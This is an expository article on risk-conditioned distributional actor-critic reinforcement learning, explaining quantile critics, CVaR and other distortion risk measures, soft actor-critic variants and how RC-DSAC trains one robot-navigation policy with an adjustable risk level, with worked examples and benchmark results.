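# Risk-conditioned distributional actor-critic methods: adjusting an agent's caution after training

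## Returns, critics and measures of risk

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. Each action earns the agent a number, its reward, and training adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward over time. Risk-conditioned distributional actor-critic methods are reinforcement learning methods that produce an agent with an adjustable risk level, a single number that a user can change after training to make the agent more or less cautious.

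The need for adjustable caution comes mostly from robotics, because a robot should be more careful in some places than in others. *Risk-Sensitive Robot Navigation* (2021), a post by the South Korean robotics laboratory NAVER LABS, describes a range from very cautious behaviour near small children to very efficient behaviour in parts of a warehouse where only robots go. Ordinary reinforcement learning fixes the degree of caution during training, which can take hours, so training a separate agent for every place would take too long. Using one agent with a compromise level of caution is not much better, because a robot cautious enough not to scare pedestrians may be too cautious to get through a narrow passage, as Choi, Dance and colleagues (2021) point out in *Risk-Conditioned Distributional Soft Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*. Their algorithm, RC-DSAC, trains one agent for many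 degrees of caution at once.

### States, actions and returns

At each moment the agent is in a state, which includes everything that affects what happens next, and it picks an action. A policy is the rule that turns a state into an action, or into a set of probabilities over actions. In Choi and colleagues' navigation task, the action is a desired forward speed and a desired turning speed, and the robot picks a new pair about every 0.15 seconds. The true state includes the position and motion of every obstacle, which the robot's sensors can't supply. The robot therefore uses the history of its observations in place of the state. Each observation contains 180 range readings, the distance and direction of the next two waypoints, and the robot's own velocity.

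The rewards in that task have plain meanings: −0.02 for every step that passes, 10 for reaching the goal, −10 for a collision, and a further term that pays for moving towards the next waypoint. The return is the discounted sum of rewards from a given moment on:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Choi and colleagues set it to 0.99, so a collision 100 decisions ahead (15 seconds) counts for about 37% of its undiscounted value, and a collision a minute ahead for about 2%. Because discounting comes before any measure of risk, a distant hazard has almost no weight in the return and almost no effect on the agent's choice, even at the most cautious setting.

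The same action in the same state can lead to different returns, because a pedestrian may step out, a wheel may slip, or the policy may pick later actions at random. The return distribution gives the probability of each return that could follow from a state and an action under a given policy. Most reinforcement learning uses only the mean of this distribution.

An actor-critic method uses two neural networks. The actor chooses actions, and the critic estimates the returns they lead to. Training alternates between the two. The critic improves its estimates for the current actor, using the fact that the return from now on equals the next reward plus γ times the return from the next state. Then the actor shifts towards the actions with the highest estimates. A separate actor is most useful when actions are continuous, because a program can compare the critic's estimates for four joystick directions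 one by one, but not for every possible pair of speeds.

### Soft actor-critic

RC-DSAC builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), an actor-critic method that Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) describe in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*. SAC is designed to succeed at a task while keeping the agent's actions as random as possible. In each state the agent receives the reward plus a bonus of α times the entropy of its policy. Entropy is the average of −log π(a|s), where π(a|s) is the probability (for continuous actions, the probability density) of action a in state s. It is larger when the policy spreads its choices over more actions. The factor α is called the temperature. A higher temperature makes the policy more random, and as α goes to zero the objective reduces to the ordinary one without the bonus. The bonus keeps the agent exploring during training and keeps the policy from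 settling on one action when several look equally good. The right temperature depends on the size of the rewards and changes as the policy improves, so Haarnoja and colleagues adjust it automatically to hold the average entropy near a target. SAC also learns from stored past experience, called the replay buffer, which reduces the number of new trials it needs. It trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates, because a single critic tends to overrate some actions and the actor then learns to favor them. *SACn* (2025) counts five networks in the algorithm: the actor, the two critics, and a slowly updated copy of each critic that stabilizes training.

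The temperature controls how random the agent's actions are. It is easy to confuse with a risk level, since both are single numbers that change the agent's behavior, but it does not change how much bad outcomes count relative to good ones. Plain SAC is risk-neutral because its critics estimate only the mean return.

### Quantiles, distortions and CVaR

Suppose a robot can reach its goal through a narrow passage or by a detour. In the passage, it crashes with probability 0.1, for a return of −10, and otherwise gets a return of 10. The detour always gives a return of 6. The mean returns are 8 for the passage and 6 for the detour, so a risk-neutral agent always takes the passage and crashes on about one trip in ten.

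An agent that is to choose differently needs to know more about the distribution than its mean, and the quantile function is a convenient way to represent it. For a fraction τ between 0 and 1, the τ-quantile Z_τ is the smallest return z such that the outcome falls at or below z with probability at least τ. For the passage, Z_τ is −10 for every τ up to 0.1 and 10 for every τ above that. For the detour, it is 6 for every τ. As τ rises from 0 to 1, Z_τ goes from the worst outcome to the best, and its unweighted average over τ is the mean return. A quantile critic learns to output these quantiles through quantile regression.

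A risk measure converts a return distribution into a single score, which the agent uses to compare actions. The mean and the worst possible return are two examples. In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, Majumdar and Pavone (2017) argue that neither is adequate as a general guide for a robot. Few passengers would accept a self-driving car that avoids crashes only on average, and a car whose sole goal was never to crash would not drive at all.

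A distortion measure uses a function ψ that maps quantile fractions to quantile fractions. The score is the average of the return quantile Z_ψ(τ) when τ is uniform between 0 and 1. If ψ(τ) = τ, the score is the mean. If ψ lowers the fractions, bad outcomes count for more.

The simplest cautious choice is ψ(τ) = βτ, which scales the fractions to the range from 0 to β. The score is then the average return over the worst β share of outcomes, called conditional value at risk (CVaR). The agent is risk-neutral when the risk level β is 1 and more cautious at lower values. A program can estimate CVaR by drawing fractions at random between 0 and β and averaging the critic's quantiles at those points.

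For the passage, take any β of at least 0.1. The worst β share of outcomes then holds all of the crashes, which make up 0.1, and β − 0.1 of successes:

CVaR = [0.1 × (−10) + (β − 0.1) × 10] / β = 10 − 2/β

This gives 8 at β = 1, 6 at β = 0.5 and 2 at β = 0.25. Below β = 0.1, only crashes count, so the score stays at −10. The detour scores 6 at every level, so the preferred route changes at β = 0.5.

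CVaR weights the crash as if its probability were 0.1/β, which is 20% at β = 0.5 and 40% at β = 0.25. Lowering β from 1 to 0.6 changes the passage's score but not the robot's route. With these payoffs, a passage with crash probability p scores higher than the detour whenever p is below 0.2β, so the robot accepts crash chances of up to 10% at β = 0.5 and up to 5% at β = 0.25. Other payoffs would give different limits at the same settings, so β itself is not a cap on the chance of a crash.

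CVaR is often computed as the average of all returns at or below the β-quantile, but this shortcut can give the wrong answer when a single outcome has a sizeable probability, as here. For the passage at β = 0.5, the quantile is 10 and every outcome is at or below it, so the shortcut gives the mean, 8, instead of the correct value, 6. *Beyond CVaR* (Moghimi and Ku, 2025) avoids this error by using a formula from Rockafellar and Uryasev, in which CVaR is the maximum over all numbers b of b + E[min(Z − b, 0)]/β, where Z is the return. The maximum occurs when b is the β-quantile, so for the passage b = 10 and the formula gives 10 + (0.1 × −20)/0.5 = 6.

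Other distortions spread the extra weight differently. Choi and colleagues also trained agents on a power-law measure. Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, tried several distortions on Atari games, including one by Wang that shifts the fractions along a normal curve. In the table, Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and β is each measure's setting on its own scale.

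| Measure | Distortion ψ(τ) | Risk-neutral at | Robot switches to the detour at |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR | βτ, with β from 0 to 1 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
| Power law | 1 − (1 − τ)^(1/(1 − β)), with β below 0 | β = 0 (the limit) | β ≈ −1.12 |
| Wang | Φ(Φ⁻¹(τ) + β), with β below 0 for caution | β = 0 | β ≈ −0.44 |

In every row, the switch happens when the crash is given a weight of 0.2 instead of its true probability of 0.1. The measures use different scales, so a setting for one does not indicate the right setting for another.

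CVaR gives no weight to outcomes above the worst β fraction, so at β = 0.1 the passage scores −10 whether the reward for success is 10 or 10,000. Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures*, count this "blindness to success" among the major drawbacks of CVaR. A simple remedy is to blend CVaR with the mean. Half the mean plus half the CVaR at β = 0.25 gives the passage a score of 5, and a larger reward for success would raise that score. The power law and Wang's measure give some weight to every outcome without blending.

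### Coherence

Some popular risk measures can lead to bad choices. Majumdar and Pavone show this for mean-variance, which is common in robotics and adds a multiple of the variance to the average cost. Suppose controller A costs 1, 2, 3 or 4 in four equally likely circumstances, and controller B costs 2, 2, 3 or 4 in the same four. A is never worse than B. With a multiplier of 1, however, A scores 3.75 and B scores 3.44, so a robot minimizing this score picks B.

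A coherent risk measure rules out mistakes of this kind. It meets four conditions, which Artzner and colleagues set out for finance in 1999. In terms of returns:

- Monotonicity: if one plan returns at least as much as another whatever happens, it scores at least as high.
- Translation invariance: a fixed bonus on every return raises the score by exactly that bonus.
- Positive homogeneity: doubling every return doubles the score.
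- Subadditivity (the name comes from papers that count costs): two plans together score at least the sum of their separate scores, so spreading risk never counts against the agent.

Majumdar and Pavone motivate their axioms for risk measures with an imaginary agency that certifies robots and requires a deposit large enough to cover the damage they might do. The deposit for two robots working together should be no larger than the sum of their separate deposits.

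Value at risk, which is a quantile, fails the last condition. Its more serious fault for safety is that it ignores how bad the outcomes below the quantile are. The 0.3-quantile of the passage is 10, and it would still be 10 if a crash returned minus ten billion, so an agent that compared 0.3-quantiles would take the passage either way. CVaR at the same level is 3.3 with the original crash return and would be extremely low with a return of minus ten billion. Banks have faced the same issue. Majumdar and Pavone recount that the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision changed its guidelines in 2014 to replace value at risk with CVaR for market risk.

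A distortion measure is coherent when the weight on the quantiles never rises from the worst outcome to the best. For a function ψ that acts on quantile fractions, this means that ψ starts at 0 and is convex or a straight line. The literature often requires a concave function instead. Wirch and Hardy's theorem, as given in *Systemic Risk* (2019), does so because the distortion there acts on cumulative probabilities, and a concave function of this kind is the inverse of a convex ψ. All the measures in the table are coherent for the settings shown. A weighting that Dabney and colleagues took from prospect theory, a model of how people judge odds, is not coherent because it is concave in one stretch and convex in another.

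Every coherent distortion measure is a weighted average of CVaRs at different levels. Majumdar and Pavone also describe the score of a coherent measure as the mean under the least favourable of a set of altered probabilities, which is the basis for the claim that CVaR protects against errors in a model.

A robot's risk measure may not need to meet all four conditions. Majumdar and Pavone question whether subadditivity suits low-level control. They imagine a humanoid robot that incurs one cost for tilting its torso and another for letting its gaze wander. The robot cannot perform either task without the other, so it cannot reduce its risk by diversifying. Subadditivity makes more sense for high-level decisions, and choosing between two routes is closer to a decision of that kind.

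### Utility functions and collision penalties

Expected utility theory, an older way of expressing caution that comes from economics, passes each return through a utility function U and averages the results. A concave U, which flattens out as returns grow, makes the agent risk-averse. The utility function changes the values of the outcomes but not their probabilities, whereas a distortion changes only the probabilities. The two approaches can rank the same pair of routes differently, although Dabney and colleagues call them "fundamentally equivalent".

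With U(z) = log(z + 11), the passage scores 2.74 and the detour 2.83, so the robot takes the detour. If the return on both routes rises by 10 points, say for a delivery the robot has already made, the scores become 3.33 and 3.30, and the robot switches to the passage. Under CVaR, the extra points could never change the robot's choice, because both scores would rise by exactly 10.

Under CVaR, an unrelated hazard can change which route a robot chooses at the same risk level. At β = 0.6, the passage scores 6.67 and the detour 6, so the robot takes the passage. Now suppose that the battery fails on half of all trips, and that the return is then −10 whichever route the robot chose. The passage scores −8.33 and the detour −7.33, so the robot switches to the detour. Battery failures take up most of the worst 60% of outcomes, and the passage's crashes fill half of what is left. An agent with a utility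 function would not switch, because its choices obey the independence axiom, under which mixing both options with the same unrelated gamble leaves the preference between them unchanged. As Dabney and colleagues explain, Yaari built the theory behind distortion measures in 1987 by replacing that axiom with one about mixing the values of outcomes.

A more obvious alternative is to keep the agent risk-neutral and penalize collisions more heavily. This works equally well in the passage example. If a crash returns −30 instead of −10, the passage's mean return falls to 6, equal to its original CVaR at β = 0.5, and the two methods agree for every crash probability up to 0.5. They differ when something other than a crash lowers the return. For example, a crowded corridor might never lead to a collision but return 14 when clear and 0 when blocked, with equal probability. The risk-neutral agent takes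 it because its mean return is 7, and increasing the collision penalty won't change that. The cautious agent avoids it because its CVaR at β = 0.5 is 0.

A penalty covers only the events its designer thought to include, and it has to be balanced against every other term in the reward. Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, argues that adding large negative rewards makes the already difficult task of reward design harder and obscures what the agent is ultimately optimising. Majumdar and Pavone call this practice "cost function hacking".

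Choi and colleagues tested the alternative by training a risk-neutral agent that takes the size of the collision penalty as an input. They compared penalties of 10 and 20 over 500 simulated episodes each. When the robot had a narrow field of view, doubling the penalty hardly reduced collisions per episode, from 1.60 to 1.58. When it had sparse range sensors, collisions fell from 1.23 to 0.81. RC-DSAC with CVaR at β = 0.25 had 0.67 and 0.19 collisions per episode in the same two settings. However, its average reward was lower, especially with the narrow view, where it collected 404 per episode compared with 488 for the agent with the doubled penalty.

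It is hard to say how much of the difference comes from the risk measure. RC-DSAC at β = 1 is also risk-neutral, and in the better of its two training variants it had 1.15 and 0.55 collisions, well below most of the penalty agent's figures. In the other variant it had 1.59 and 1.00, which is no clear improvement. Doubling the penalty is also a fairly mild change, since in the passage example the penalty has to be tripled to match β = 0.5.

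A designer who uses a risk measure still has to set the rewards carefully. NAVER LABS's robot lost 10 points for any collision, regardless of severity. If a scrape and a serious crash produce the same return, the risk measure treats them the same at every value of β. NAVER LABS suggests larger penalties for more severe collisions.

Aleatoric uncertainty, as Rigter defines it, comes from chance in the environment, and more data does not remove it. A robot that knows it will crash on one in ten trips through the passage still cannot tell whether it will crash on the next one. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the agent's lack of knowledge, so more data can remove it. For example, if the robot has made only three trips, the true crash rate might be one in ten or one in three, and more trips would help it find out which.

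## How a quantile critic learns the distribution of returns

The relation that an ordinary critic uses to learn the mean return also holds for the whole return distribution. If Z(s, a) is the random return that follows action a in state s, the distributional Bellman equation is

Z(s, a) =ᴰ r + γ Z(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the policy picks there, and the D means that the two sides have the same distribution. Suppose the robot is one step away from the narrow passage, and the step costs 0.02. With γ at 0.99, its return is −9.92 with probability 0.1 and 9.88 with probability 0.9. If chance decides which state comes next, the return distribution is a mixture of the distributions for the possible next states, each scaled and shifted in this way.

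A critic can start from any guess and repeatedly replace it with the right-hand side of the equation. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos proved in 2017 that, for a fixed policy, each replacement multiplies the largest Wasserstein distance between two guesses by γ or less, so all guesses converge to the true distribution. In its simplest form, the Wasserstein distance is the average gap between two quantile functions. The proof does not directly cover a policy that changes during training, and Dabney and colleagues note that convergence to the best policy then needs a more involved argument.

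### Quantile regression

Quantile regression estimates a quantile from samples. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration* (2019) traces it to a 1978 paper by Koenker and Bassett. Let u be the target minus the current estimate. The loss for fraction τ is

ℓ_τ(u) = τ·|u| if the target is above the estimate, and (1 − τ)·|u| if it is below.

For a low quantile, a target below the estimate therefore counts much more than a target above it.

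Estimates of the passage's 0.05-quantile and 0.95-quantile both start at 0, and the learning rate is 0.1. If the robot gets through, the target is 10, so both errors are 10. The low estimate rises by 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, and the high estimate rises by 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095. After a crash, the error is −10, and the low estimate falls by 0.095 while the high one falls by 0.005. Over 20 trips with two crashes, the low estimate falls by 0.10 and the high one rises by 1.70. With more trips, they approach the true quantiles, −10 and 10. In general, an estimate stops drifting when a share τ of the targets lies below it.

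In this example, the low estimate moves 17 times more slowly than the high one because the crashes that pull it down are rare. This is a problem for cautious agents, which depend most on the low quantiles.

Most implementations also smooth the loss. Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017) suspected in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* that the sharp corner at zero would hamper neural networks, so they made the loss quadratic for errors smaller than a threshold, usually 1. This helped a little in their tests on Atari games, but the critic no longer learns exact quantiles. With a threshold of 1, the estimate of the passage's 0.05-quantile settles near −9.5 instead of −10.

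### Comparing every pair of quantiles

The robot can't wait for the end of every trip to learn from it, so the critic builds its targets from its own estimates for the next state. It draws N fractions τᵢ for the current state and, independently, N′ fractions τ′ⱼ for the next one. For every pair it computes a temporal-difference error,

δᵢⱼ = r + γ Z_τ′ⱼ(s′, a′) − Z_τᵢ(s, a)

and the loss is the sum of ℓ_τᵢ(δᵢⱼ) over all pairs, divided by N′. The next state's quantiles act as equally likely samples of the return, so only τᵢ sets the weights. They come from the slowly updated copy of the critic.

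Comparing each quantile only with the same quantile of the next state would be simpler, but it gives wrong answers. Suppose the next state is A or B with equal probability. From A, the return is 0 with probability 0.4 and 10 otherwise, and from B it is always 10. The overall chance of a 0 is 0.2, so the 0.3-quantile is 10. With same-quantile matching, the targets for the 0.3-quantile would be 0 from A and 10 from B, equally often, so the estimate would settle at 0.

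Dabney and colleagues varied N and N′ between 1 and 64 on six Atari games. A larger N made early learning much faster, and setting both to 8 gave most of the long-term benefit.

### From fixed quantiles to any quantile

The first of these critics, QR-DQN (Dabney and colleagues, 2017), extended the deep Q-network (DQN), an agent that plays Atari games by estimating the mean return of each joystick action. An earlier distributional version of DQN, C51, fixed a set of possible returns in advance and learned their probabilities, so its designer had to know the range of returns. QR-DQN instead fixes the probabilities and learns the returns. For each action, it outputs N quantiles, whose levels are the midpoints of N equal slices of the interval from 0 to 1. This choice of levels minimizes the Wasserstein error. Dabney and colleagues used 200 quantiles on Atari, so CVaR at β = 0.1 is the average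 of the lowest 20 outputs.

A version of the method was tested in a small grid world to check that it learns the right distribution. Wind and random moves gave the distribution of returns several peaks. The true distribution was measured with 1,000 simulated runs, and the learned distribution approached it over 10,000 episodes.

Implicit quantile networks (IQN), introduced by Dabney and colleagues in 2018, take τ as an input. The network converts τ into cosine features, multiplies them with its features of the state, and outputs the τ-quantile for each action. A user can therefore request any quantile, and the accuracy depends on the size of the network and the amount of training rather than on a fixed number of outputs. With ordinary risk-neutral choices, IQN's median score over 57 Atari games was 218% of a human baseline, compared with 193% for QR-DQN and 79% for DQN.

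*Fully Parameterized Quantile Function for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2019) introduces FQF, in which one network proposes the fractions for each state and action, and a second network estimates the quantiles at those fractions. The first network learns to choose fractions that reduce the Wasserstein error over the whole distribution. A very cautious agent uses only the bottom of the distribution, so the fractions that are best overall may not be the best for that agent.

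### Why continuous control needs an actor

IQN chooses an action by drawing 32 fractions, averaging the corresponding quantiles for each action, and picking the action with the highest average. For four joystick directions, it computes 128 quantiles.

Choi and colleagues call this approach impossible for continuous actions, although a coarse search is possible when the actions have few dimensions. For their robot, searching a grid of 100 forward speeds and 100 turning speeds would require computing 320,000 quantiles for each decision, and the robot makes a decision about every 0.15 seconds. Even a coarse search is impractical for a simulated humanoid with 17 joint controls, because ten settings per control give 10¹⁷ combinations. Training would also require repeating the search for every target.

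An actor replaces the search with a network that outputs a good action directly, but the actor's degree of caution then becomes part of its weights. An IQN agent can switch to another risk measure by drawing different fractions when it picks an action. To switch without retraining, an actor needs the risk level as an input, which RC-DSAC adds.

### Quantile DSAC

Two different algorithms have the name distributional soft actor-critic. RC-DSAC builds on the one that Ma, Xia and colleagues (2020), in *DSAC*, made by combining soft actor-critic with a quantile critic. It learns the distribution of the soft return, which includes SAC's entropy bonus from the next step onwards:

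Z(s, a) = r₀ + γ[r₁ − α log π(a₁|s₁)] + γ²[r₂ − α log π(a₂|s₂)] + …

Each training step draws a batch of transitions from the replay buffer, 256 in the experiments of Ma and colleagues, and samples a next action a′ from the current actor for each one. The algorithm has two critics, Z¹ and Z², each with a slowly updated copy, and it builds the targets from the lower of the two copies' quantiles at every fraction:

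yⱼ = r + γ[min(Z¹_τ′ⱼ(s′, a′), Z²_τ′ⱼ(s′, a′)) − α log π(a′|s′)]

Each critic then minimizes the pairwise quantile loss between these targets and its own quantiles for (s, a).

Taking the minimum at every fraction is more pessimistic than taking the lower mean, as SAC does. If one critic gives two equally likely returns of −10 and 10 and the other gives 0 and 4, their means are 0 and 2, so SAC would use 0. Taking the minimum at each fraction gives −10 and 4, whose mean is −3. Ma and colleagues argue that the smaller estimates make their critics more accurate, and show that their two critics' estimates differ less than SAC's. Neither smaller estimates nor closer agreement establishes accuracy, since an estimate can be too low and two critics can share an error.

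Each target also depends on a single sampled next action, so the critic learns the spread caused by the actor's randomness only over many updates. In *Exploration with Multi-Sample Target Values for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Teng, van de Panne and Wood (2022) instead pooled the quantiles of several next actions. They combined this with an exploration bonus, and after 200,000 steps their agent averaged 2,218 on a humanoid task, compared with 1,154 for the single-sample version. However, the results varied a lot between runs, and the new agent did worse on a four-legged robot.

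The actor's objective needs a single score for each action. The risk-neutral version uses the mean of the critic's quantiles, and the actor maximizes this mean minus α log π(a|s), as in SAC. For the risk-sensitive version, the 2025 journal article by Ma, Chen and colleagues separates the return into a reward part Z_R and an entropy part Z_H. The actor maximizes

ρ[Z_R(s, a)] + α E[Z_H(s, a)] − α log π(a|s)

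where ρ is the risk measure, estimated from the reward quantiles. The actor computes its action from the state and some random noise, so training can trace how a small change in the actor's weights alters the action, and how the altered action raises or lowers those quantiles.

Ma and colleagues prove that the risk-neutral algorithm converges under idealized conditions. Their proof uses the mean return to show that each new policy is at least as good as the last, so it does not cover the risk-sensitive objective. Dabney and colleagues listed convergence under distortion measures as an open question in 2018.

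### Benchmark results

The journal article compares risk-neutral agents on six simulated walking and running tasks. The scores below are the best average returns reached within 3 million training steps, averaged over six runs. TD4, which Ma and colleagues built for comparison, has the same quantile critic but no entropy bonus.

| Task | Quantile DSAC | TD4 | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4,138 | 4,034 | 3,634 |
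| Walker2d | 5,624 | 5,797 | 5,361 |
| HalfCheetah | 15,725 | 13,396 | 15,148 |
| Ant | 7,729 | 5,791 | 6,387 |
| Humanoid | 8,673 | 7,256 | 6,547 |
| BipedalWalkerHardcore | 318 | 318 | −36 |

Quantile DSAC beats SAC on every task, by 32% on Humanoid but only 4% on HalfCheetah and 5% on Walker2d, where the gaps are smaller than the variation between runs. TD4 scores slightly higher than Quantile DSAC on Walker2d and matches it on the last task. Using each run's best score favors algorithms whose performance fluctuates.

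These gains have little to do with risk. Ma and colleagues note that the standard tasks in MuJoCo, the physics simulator behind the first five, are deterministic, so the randomness in the returns comes mainly from the agent's own actions. It isn't clear why learning the distribution helps an agent that uses only the mean. One conjecture is that predicting many quantiles helps the network learn better internal features, but Choi and colleagues found little evidence for it. The Atari experiments with different numbers of fractions also count somewhat against it, because IQN with just one fraction on each side of the loss still scored about three times as high as DQN in the long run.

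Ma and colleagues tested risk-sensitive agents on two navigation tasks with a circular danger zone. The agent risks a random penalty inside the zone, and both the chance of a penalty and the expected penalty are highest at the centre. In the first task, the agent controls a simple point and the penalty is 10. In the second, it controls a four-legged "ant" and must learn to walk as well as navigate, and the penalty is 200. They trained a separate agent for each objective, with five runs of each, and tested every agent on 100 episodes.

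| Training objective | Point: mean return | Point: worst 10% | Ant: mean return | Ant: worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (risk-neutral) | −7.20 | −13.61 | −442 | −813 |
| CVaR, β = 0.25 | −7.13 | −11.04 | −427 | −776 |
| CVaR, β = 0.1 | −7.35 | −10.80 | −920 | −1,623 |
| Wang, β = −0.75 | −7.12 | −11.28 | −384 | −651 |
| Mean minus downside semideviation | −7.20 | −11.01 | −397 | −718 |
| Prospect theory weighting | −7.16 | −12.89 | −423 | −779 |

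(Ma and colleagues write Wang's setting as 0.75, because their distortion acts on cumulative probabilities. The downside semideviation is like a standard deviation but counts only returns below the mean.)

On the point task, the cautious agents improved the worst outcomes with almost no reduction in the mean, and the agent trained with CVaR at β = 0.1 had the best worst-10% average. On the ant task, the same objective produced by far the worst agent, even on the worst-10% average it was trained to maximize, which was twice as bad as the risk-neutral agent's. Ma and colleagues attribute the failure to poor exploration, arguing that CVaR at β = 0.1 gives too little weight to high returns, so the ant did not learn to complete the task in time. The agent trained with Wang's measure, which gives some weight to every outcome, had the best ant result in every column.

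CVaR at β = 0.25 improved the ant's worst-10% average by only 37 points, well within the variation between runs. The results on this harder task are therefore good evidence for Wang's measure but little evidence for moderate CVaR. Training with a lower β can also make the worst outcomes worse if the agent never becomes competent.

### Gaussian DSAC

*Distributional Soft Actor-Critic with Three Refinements* (Duan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes the other algorithm called distributional soft actor-critic, which has a different purpose, and an improved version, DSAC-T. The critic treats the return as normally distributed and outputs its mean Q and standard deviation σ. The actor maximizes the mean, so the agent is risk-neutral.

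The Gaussian critic is mainly meant to reduce overestimated values, the problem that leads SAC to use two critics. It learns by maximizing the likelihood of each sampled target y under its normal distribution. Each update moves the mean Q by an amount proportional to (y − Q)/σ², so an error of 10 moves it 25 times less when σ is 10 than when σ is 2. Noisy targets therefore change the estimate less, and Duan and colleagues derive that the overestimation shrinks as the variance grows.

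The original version was sometimes unstable, and its designers had to tune the scale of the rewards for each task. DSAC-T makes three changes:

- It updates the mean towards the expected target instead of a random sample.
- It trains two return distributions and uses the one with the lower mean.
- It replaces the fixed limit on extreme targets with one based on the learned variance, and rescales the updates by a variance-based weight so that their size depends less on the scale of the rewards.

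Duan and colleagues report that DSAC-T matched or beat SAC and four other common algorithms on every task they tested, without tuning for each task.

A normal distribution is reasonable for that purpose but poor for measuring tails. The passage has a mean return of 8 and a standard deviation of 6. At the mild setting of β = 0.5, a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation has a CVaR of 3.2, which overstates the risk because the true value is 6. At the severe setting of β = 0.1, its CVaR is −2.5, which greatly understates the risk because the true value is −10.

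A Gaussian critic also cannot distinguish a rare disaster from a rare windfall. A third route that returned 6 on nine trips out of ten and 26 on the tenth would again have a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 6, so the critic would give it the same score as the passage at every β. At β = 0.5 the robot would choose the detour, which always returns 6, even though the third route never returns less than 6. For normal distributions, CVaR is always the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation, and such rules can break monotonicity in the same way as mean-variance. Other critics can represent more shapes. *Distributional Soft Actor-critic With Diffusion Policy*, for example, represents returns with several peaks by using a diffusion model, which generates samples by gradually removing noise.

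### Crossing quantiles and the entropy bonus

A quantile critic can represent a skewed tail, but the loss does not force its quantiles to be in order. The 0.1-quantile should never exceed the 0.2-quantile, yet a network that learns each from noisy targets can output them in the wrong order. Suppose it outputs −2 for all fractions below 0.1 and −4 for fractions from 0.1 to 0.2. CVaR is then −2 at β = 0.1 and −3 at β = 0.2, so the same action looks better at the more cautious setting, which is impossible for a real distribution.

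*Quantile Q-Learning* (2025) mentions variants of these critics that keep the quantiles in the correct order. Ma and colleagues name three improved methods of generating quantiles, including a non-crossing version of QR-DQN and one built from monotonic splines, but they tested only the approaches of QR-DQN, IQN and FQF in quantile DSAC. They chose random fractions, as in IQN, because these performed better than fixed fractions and needed fewer parameters than learned ones. Quantiles in the correct order may still not match the real distribution of outcomes.

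The entropy bonus causes a different problem. When a risk measure acts on the soft return, the worst β share of outcomes is determined by reward and bonus combined. With a temperature of 0.2, the value Ma and colleagues used for most tasks, one extra unit of entropy at every future step adds about 20 to the soft return when γ is 0.99. The penalty for a collision in Choi and colleagues' task is only 10. A bonus that was the same everywhere would not affect the robot's choices, but a robot can usually vary its actions more freely in open space than in a narrow passage. The soft return may therefore favour open space for reasons unrelated to the chance of a crash.

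The RC-DSAC critic of Choi and colleagues learns quantiles of the soft return, which includes entropy as well as reward. Its β therefore selects the worst soft returns, which do not always come from the episodes with the lowest reward. The journal version of quantile DSAC removes this problem by using separate outputs for reward and entropy. This adds little to the network because the two outputs share all but the last layer.

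## Training one policy for many risk levels

RC-DSAC gives β to quantile DSAC's networks as an extra input and varies it during training, so one actor learns responses to the same situation that range from cautious to neutral.

### The training loop

Choi and colleagues train RC-DSAC in a simulator that runs ten robots at a time. Training repeats these steps:

1. Each robot draws a β at random, uniformly between 0 and 1 for CVaR, and keeps it for an episode of 1,000 decisions.
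2. The robot drives with the policy π(a|s, β), and the replay buffer stores each transition. A robot that reaches its goal gets a new one.
3. The algorithm takes a batch of 100 stored experiences and pairs each with a β. The current actor proposes a next action a′ at that β.
4. The critic's quantiles move towards targets that the slowly updated copy, the target critic, computes for the same β.
5. The actor shifts towards actions with a higher risk-adjusted score at that β.

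After training, the user sets β freely and the weights stay as they are.

The temporal-difference error is the one from quantile DSAC with β added to every network:

δᵢⱼ = r + γ[Z′_τ′ⱼ(s′, a′; β) − α log π(a′|s′, β)] − Z_τᵢ(s, a; β)

Here Z′ is the target critic. The fractions τ still cover the whole range from 0 to 1 at every β, so at a cautious setting the critic doesn't learn only the bad outcomes. It learns the full return distribution of an agent that acts at that β. The actor then maximizes, on average over states and levels,

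E_τ[Z_ψ(τ;β)(s, a; β)] − α log π(a|s, β)

In the first term, ψ uses the risk level to determine which quantiles count. The critic also takes the risk level as an input, so those quantiles describe the returns of the policy conditioned on that level.

RC-DSAC converts β into 64 numbers before passing it to the networks, because NAVER LABS considers a single number too poor an input for good generalization across risk levels. The numbers are cos(πiβ) for 64 whole-number values of i, as in IQN's treatment of τ. Those with a small i change slowly as β changes, and those with a large i change quickly, so even neighbouring levels give the networks clearly different inputs. When β rises from 0.25 to 0.3, the number for i = 1 falls from 0.71 to 0.59, while the number for i = 10 falls from 0 to −1.

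Another layer turns this embedding into 128 numbers. The actor multiplies each of them by the corresponding number in a 128-number summary of the robot's observations so far, which lets β amplify or suppress individual features of the scene. The critic does the same with the joined embeddings of β and τ.

For the power-law measure, β ranges from −2 to 0 in training. The cosines repeat over that range, so −0.5 and −1.5 give the same 64 numbers. An implementation therefore has to rescale β to between 0 and 1 before computing the embedding.

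The problem of how to supply a risk level also arises with language models. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained one model to respond at an adjustable CVaR level. Letting the level alter some of the model's weights gave more reliable control than writing it into the prompt. They also proved that, under their assumptions, a policy within ε of the best possible score at every training level is within ε + 2Lh of the best at every level in the range, including those between training levels. Here h is the largest gap between neighbouring training levels, and the constant L limits how fast the scores can change with the level.

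The proof covers single responses, not long sequences of actions, but L matters for robots too. CVaR changes faster at the cautious end of the scale. In the earlier example, the passage's score is 10 − 2/β, and its slope is 2 at β = 1 and 32 at β = 0.25. RC-DSAC draws its levels uniformly, so it doesn't train more at the levels where a small change in β has the largest effect.

### Storing or resampling the level

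In the variant that Choi and colleagues call "stored", the replay buffer keeps each experience with the β the robot was using, and step 3 uses only that β. In the "resampling" variant, the algorithm draws a new β each time an experience appears in a batch.

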